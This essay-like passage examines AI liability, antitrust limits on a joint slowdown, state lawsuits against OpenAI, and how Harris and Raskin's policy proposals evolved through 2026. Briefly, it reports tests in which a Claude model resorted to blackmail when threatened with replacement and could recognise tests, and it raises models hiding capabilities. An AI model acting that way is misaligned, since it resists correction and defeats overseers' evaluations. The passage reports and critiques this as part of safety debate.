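Liability may be harder to prove for AI than for most products. Users contribute to many of the harms through what they ask and do, as an article in Lawfare points out, although some courts have allowed product claims against social media companies anyway. The lawyer Mackenzie Arnold warned in a statement to the Senate that when a model causes harm through an unexpected ability, courts may call the harm unforeseeable and refuse to impose liability. *The A.I. Dilemma* presented unplanned abilities as one of the main dangers, so liability could be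 weakest for some of the harms that most worried Harris and Raskin.

Liability also deters a firm too little when the firm could not pay the full damages. If a firm with assets of 5 faces a one-in-ten chance of owing 20, it can lose only 5, so its expected cost is 0.5 rather than 2. An article in Noema argues that once damages exceed a company's assets, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster could get. It suggests that courts impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, though this would help only if a smaller accident comes first.

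Foreign competitors are another problem. If firm B is beyond the reach of American courts, it still gains by releasing early, while firm A still does best by testing, so A ends up with 1 and B with 4. American courts can often reach a foreign company that sells to Americans, but it is much harder to collect from the foreign maker of an open-weight model that anyone can download for free.

### The states against OpenAI

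On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a state court. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Harris and Raskin predicted in 2023 that chatbots would compete for intimacy, and the states describe much the same business strategy.

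The legal theory resembles the one against Meta. The states say that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and they want penalties, damages and changes to the product. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to align with human values. That is close to the proof of safety that Harris and Raskin asked for, but it is a lot to ask of a state judge applying a consumer law, given that Biedscheid would not even ban autoplay.

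OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system could be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company".

Florida had sued in June under product liability law. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, discussed that case in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Liability* (2026). She argued that "every law is an AI law", because no statute exempts complex technology. In her view, the useful precedent is the case against the tobacco company Philip Morris, which depended on what executives knew and concealed. She pointed to a mass shooting in British Columbia. Before the shooting, OpenAI employees had flagged the attacker's messages and asked the company to act. OpenAI banned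 the attacker, who was able to rejoin, and Sam Altman later apologised to the town.

Such evidence could help show that OpenAI knew of a danger, but the states would still have to connect its choices to the harm. Section 230 may protect OpenAI less than it protects Meta, because ChatGPT's answers are not posts by other users. The suits are too recent to show whether judges will agree.

### Antitrust and a joint slowdown

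Liability gives each company its own reason to slow down. Harris and Raskin also wanted companies to coordinate, which carries a legal risk because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between two firms to test for longer would also delay products that customers want.

A concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it believed low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could argue that a shared testing standard differs from a ban on bidding, but an agreement to hold back all powerful models would be harder to defend.

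The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, because executives can reach the same opinion separately.

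Competitors may generally lobby together for a law that slows them all, and obey it once it passes, without violating the Sherman Act. This makes legislation a safer way for them to slow down together than a private agreement, if Congress is willing to act.

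## How Harris and Raskin's answers changed, 2024 to 2026

In the summer of 2024, Harris and Raskin still had some reason to expect Congress to act. In the Center for Humane Technology's *This Moment in AI* (2024), released on August 12, they reviewed the year and a half since *The A.I. Dilemma* and reported, among other updates, that the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act, a bill on social media. The House never voted on the bill, so it died when that Congress ended.

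The recommended reading included *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive soon. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a person. In their 2023 talk, the hosts had set aside the topic of AI that outgrows human control, but by 2025 they were discussing it openly.

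Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2024* (2024) followed on December 19. Its reading list shows the subjects more clearly than the answers. The list included the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after an intimate relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and whose mother was suing over his death. The hosts had predicted in 2023 that chatbots would compete for intimacy. The list also included Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 and the Oviedo Convention, a treaty that restricts changes to human genes that children would inherit. In both cases, governments had refused to allow a use of technology, and the hosts increasingly wanted them to do the same with AI.

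### Why companies keep releasing harmful products

The first question in Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025) came from Aralyn, a student in California. She asked why technology companies kept releasing products despite their "horrific and preventable" effects, and said that profit seemed too simple an explanation. Raskin agreed, arguing that a company that cared only about profit would worry about lawsuits over copyright and over teenagers' suicides. Harris added that many AI companies were not profitable, and said that they wanted dominance.

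He described the race as a loop. A company launches an impressive model and attracts users, which helps it raise money. It spends the money on engineers, chips and data centers, and its users supply more training data. It then trains a better model and starts again. A company that delays one launch therefore begins the next round with fewer users, less money and less data.

Harris thought executives also believed that if they did not build AGI first, someone else would build it and have power over them forever. To someone who believes this, almost any harm along the way is "acceptable collateral damage".

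Profit and dominance are harder to separate than the hosts suggested. Investors often accept years of losses in the hope of a near-monopoly later, and Harris spoke of the dollars at the end of the rainbow. When another listener asked why companies gave expensive AI to children, who have no money, the hosts gave largely commercial reasons, saying that children may stay with a product for life, their chats are useful training data, and their parents have credit cards.

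The argument also creates a problem for liability. In the earlier two-firm example, releasing early gained a firm 1 point, so expected damages of 2 were enough to deter it. If dominance is worth 100 and an early release raises the firm's chance of winning it by five percentage points, that adds 5 to the gain, making it 6, and damages of 2 are no longer enough. Yet Harris announced in the same episode that CHT had endorsed the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would make companies liable for defective AI products. Liability could still change features that matter little to the race, but the hosts had just explained why even children's chats matter to it.

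Harris reported that an Anthropic co-founder was willing to endorse such liability but needed other companies to do the same. The hosts wanted more such conditional promises, and advised people inside companies to use their position to bring competitors and governments together. They would not start an AI company themselves, because it would have to compete for users on the same terms. Raskin said that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety and had become another competitor.

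### AGI and models that hide what they can do

Erik, a listener in Germany, asked why people were so sure that AI progress would not flatten out. Raskin cited self-play, in which a program plays a game against itself millions of times and finds strategies no human has used. This is weaker evidence than he suggested, because the program can learn from the exact result of each game, and there is no comparable result to learn from in running a company or advising a patient. Still, progress did not flatten over the following year.

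Harris cited a forecast by Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg of a roughly 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That date has not arrived, and a 50% forecast is hard to prove wrong. The title of an interview with Harris from about November 2025, available on the transcription service Cockatoo, includes a two-year deadline, which would fall in late 2027. The wording may be the show's rather than Harris's.

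Harris distinguished whether people can build such machines from whether they will. He said countries had chosen not to build cobalt bombs, which would spread long-lasting fallout, or blinding laser weapons. But China had developed a blinding laser before states agreed to ban such weapons in 1995. A bigger problem with his comparison is that few people stood to get rich from either weapon, whereas the hosts had just described AGI as a prize large enough to make lawsuits irrelevant.

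Harris wanted nobody to build superintelligent AI that people do not know how to control until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it was safe. This is much harder to achieve than the slower public deployment he and Raskin asked for in 2023, but it would also stop companies from racing inside their laboratories.

Another listener, Ben, asked how anyone would know if an AI had already reached AGI and was hiding it. Harris replied that Anthropic's new Claude 4.5 had resorted to blackmail less often than earlier models when testers threatened to replace it, but was also better at recognizing tests, so it might have behaved better because it recognized these. The blackmail happened in invented scenarios that left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. But if models can recognize tests, good results on any test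 become less reassuring. Researchers try to address this by looking inside a model for activity linked to deception, but Harris thought that models were becoming more powerful much faster than these methods were improving.

### What a good future requires

When Daniel, from Los Angeles, asked what the world would look like if AI went really well, Raskin said Daniel should ask what would happen if *incentives* went well. He said the present incentive was to train machines to do everything people do and then use them to outcompete people for resources. Harris thought a good future might simply be one in which the bad things do not happen. Neither said which incentives they would replace the current ones with, and when a listener asked about new institutions, they joked about two men in California designing a civilization.

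Their advice to ordinary people also changed. In 2023 Harris told people to call their members of Congress. Two years later Aralyn, in a second question, said politicians were lagging behind the companies and asked what else she could do. Raskin suggested that listeners list the five or ten most influential people they knew and talk to each about the risks.

### The AI Roadmap

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) gave a fuller answer in the spring of 2026 with a report, *The AI Roadmap*, which sets out seven principles and measures to put them into practice through norms, laws and product design. CHT's policy director, Camille Carlton, and senior policy analyst, Pete Furlong, explained four of the principles in the center's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*.

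| Principle | Norms | Laws and product design |
|---|---|---|
| Companies answer for the harm their AI causes | AI is a product, and responsibility lies with its maker | Product liability; safeguards comparable to seatbelts and airbags |
| AI respects people's humanity | People should not treat AI as human | No legal personhood for AI; chatbots that do not imitate people |
| AI assists workers instead of replacing them | People deserve work, a living wage and a say in new technology | Taxes that favor employing people; apprenticeships; help for displaced workers, partly at AI companies' expense |
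| Companies show that AI is safe before release | Companies cannot "grade their own homework" | Independent testing, audits and protection for whistleblowers |

Carlton outlines the future CHT wants, in which AI would strengthen democracy and rights instead of concentrating power, companies would face strict limits on how they build and use it, and its builders would have wisdom and responsibility to match their power.

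Furlong expected the three kinds of change to reinforce each other, with new norms increasing public demand for laws, laws pushing companies towards safer designs, and safer products changing what people expect. Harris cited social media as an encouraging precedent. He and Raskin had talked in 2013 about the need for a "Big Tobacco" trial, and one was now happening. AI would have to change much faster than social media had for the Roadmap to help with the dangers that most worried him.

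The principle on work is the largest addition to their 2023 case. Furlong argued that only massive automation could justify the trillions of dollars going into AI, and that even a generous safety net would not replace the purpose people find in their jobs. But it is hard to write a law that separates assisting workers from replacing them, because a tool that lets one clerk do the work of three assists that clerk and may put the other two out of work.

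On personhood, Carlton pointed to Setzer's case, in which Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. She thought accepting this argument would be a first step towards giving chatbots legal rights and would shield companies from blame. But she acknowledged that the company relied on the rights of listeners, and people can have a right to hear something even if its source has no rights. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as speech.

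The hosts summed up their own wishes as proposed laws named after films. For example, a "No WALL-E" law would protect people's attention, and a "Prevent Her" law would forbid chatbots that imitate people. The "No HAL 9000" law comes closest to the proof of safety they wanted in 2023, because it would keep AI out of sensitive infrastructure unless someone could verify that the AI was controllable.

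They also asked American listeners to find out where midterm candidates stood on AI, and Furlong predicted it would be an important issue. He was right, at least about data centers. The appeal to voters is hard to reconcile with the hosts' earlier claim that 2024 would be "the last human election". Neither that claim nor the survey figure about extinction came up in the 2025 answers or the Roadmap episode.

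### "The AI Doc" and the charge of exaggeration

Harris and Raskin are among about 40 people interviewed in *The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas on March 27, 2026. In Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, they said they hoped it would do for AI what *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had done for nuclear weapons. More than 100 million people watched *The Day After* in one night. President Reagan wrote that it left him "greatly depressed", and four years later he signed a treaty to begin cutting nuclear arsenals. Harris accepted that the 1983 film had not brought this about by itself.

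Daniel Kwan, one of the documentary's producers, observed that nuclear war has one obvious worst case, which everyone can picture and reject, while AI could go wrong in many unrelated ways. Harris saw this as a reason to bring the dangers together, and he counted a data center on old farmland, a niece who cannot find a job and a model that goes rogue as parts of the same problem. Combining them may help to build a large movement, but it also makes the case look better supported than it is, because evidence about farmland doesn't show that models will go rogue.

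He answered people who stress the benefits by saying that cancer drugs do not prevent biological weapons, whereas a biological weapon could leave a society unable to enjoy the drugs. This is a sharper version of his 2023 reply that a dysfunctional society would miss out on many benefits. The argument works for disasters that would wreck a society, but less well for smaller harms. It also separates the benefits from the risks too neatly, since the science that produces new drugs could produce vaccines against an engineered disease, and delay harms people who die waiting for a treatment.

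The hosts did give such critics a hearing. Harris debated the risks and benefits with the writer Tobias Rose-Stockwell in Your Undivided Attention's *Feed Drop* (2025), and the solutions they explored included narrow AI, which does one kind of task. In early 2026 the Center for Humane Technology also released a debate about pausing AI between Raskin and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Sam Hammond, an economist who puts innovation first, was the guest in Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, which was about finding a course between centralized control and chaos. Harris answered listeners who found the hosts gloomy by quoting the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's line that "the critics are the true optimists". The line defends the hosts' motives, but it does not help anyone judge Raskin's claim that AI will matter much more than nuclear weapons did.

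### Ben Buchanan and the race with China

In March 2023 Harris told NBC, in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, that companies could not release AI so quickly "and also get it right". FOX News Radio's *Extra* (2026) still used the phrase in the title of an interview with him in September 2026. Researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of knowingly gambling with human lives. That week Harris also spoke to TMZ, whose *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026) described the race as one of companies, countries and billionaires' egos.

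Ben Buchanan, who was President Biden's special adviser on AI, thinks democracies have to win the race between countries. In *The Bitter Struggle*, Buchanan and Collins (2026) argue that AI may soon outperform people at virtually every cognitive task, and that whoever wields it will have a power unlike any in history. They add that how democracies win may matter most of all. A year earlier, in *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) warned that the American lead was less secure than it looked and called for a bargain between the technology companies and the government.

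Buchanan came on the podcast in late 2026, and the Center for Humane Technology asked in the episode's title whether this was "a race or a trap". Raskin accepts much of Buchanan's premise. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, he said a leader in AI could out-hack its enemies, perhaps shut down their AIs, and quickly dominate weapons development. If so, losing to China would be very dangerous, which supports Buchanan. The hosts disagree with him mainly about whether the winner could control what it had built.

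A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice between racing and an agreement depends on the risk that the winner loses control of its AI. Suppose Americans value winning at 10, a Chinese victory at −10, an AI that nobody controls at −100, and a verified agreement to stop at 0. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning and the winner always keeps control, racing is worth 6 on average. If the winner has a 10% chance of losing control, racing is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, so an agreement is better. The two options are equal when that chance is about 5.7%. But if the United States stops alone and China continues with the same 10% risk, the result is −19, which is worse than racing. Buchanan's case is therefore strong against a one-sided pause, while the hosts' case depends on an agreement that both countries would keep.

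They have questioned whether the two countries are even in the same race. In December 2025 the Center for Humane Technology released a conversation in which Harris asked Selina Xu and Matt Sheehan, who study China, about Western misconceptions of Chinese AI and whether the two countries could cooperate. An article in Lawfare makes the related objection that the race metaphor implies a finish line. The article accepts that American superiority is somewhat beneficial, but not that it justifies skipping the usual cost-benefit analysis of regulation.

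Carlton had a simpler reply to companies that cite competition with China to oppose state laws. She said most of the state bills are about things like chatbots, and asked how a chatbot helps the United States compete. By Harris's account of the loop, chatbots help quite a lot, because they bring in the users, money and data that companies need to build the next model.

Harris joked on The Great Simplification in March 2026 that CHT had shut down because the United States and China had signed an agreement on AI. That autumn, he and Raskin went to Iceland, where world leaders discussed coordinating on AI in the room where Reagan and Gorbachev had met in 1986. The 1986 meeting ended without a deal, and the treaty that followed in 1987 relied on inspectors who could count missiles. An agreement on AI would need some way to check what a rival is training in its data centers.
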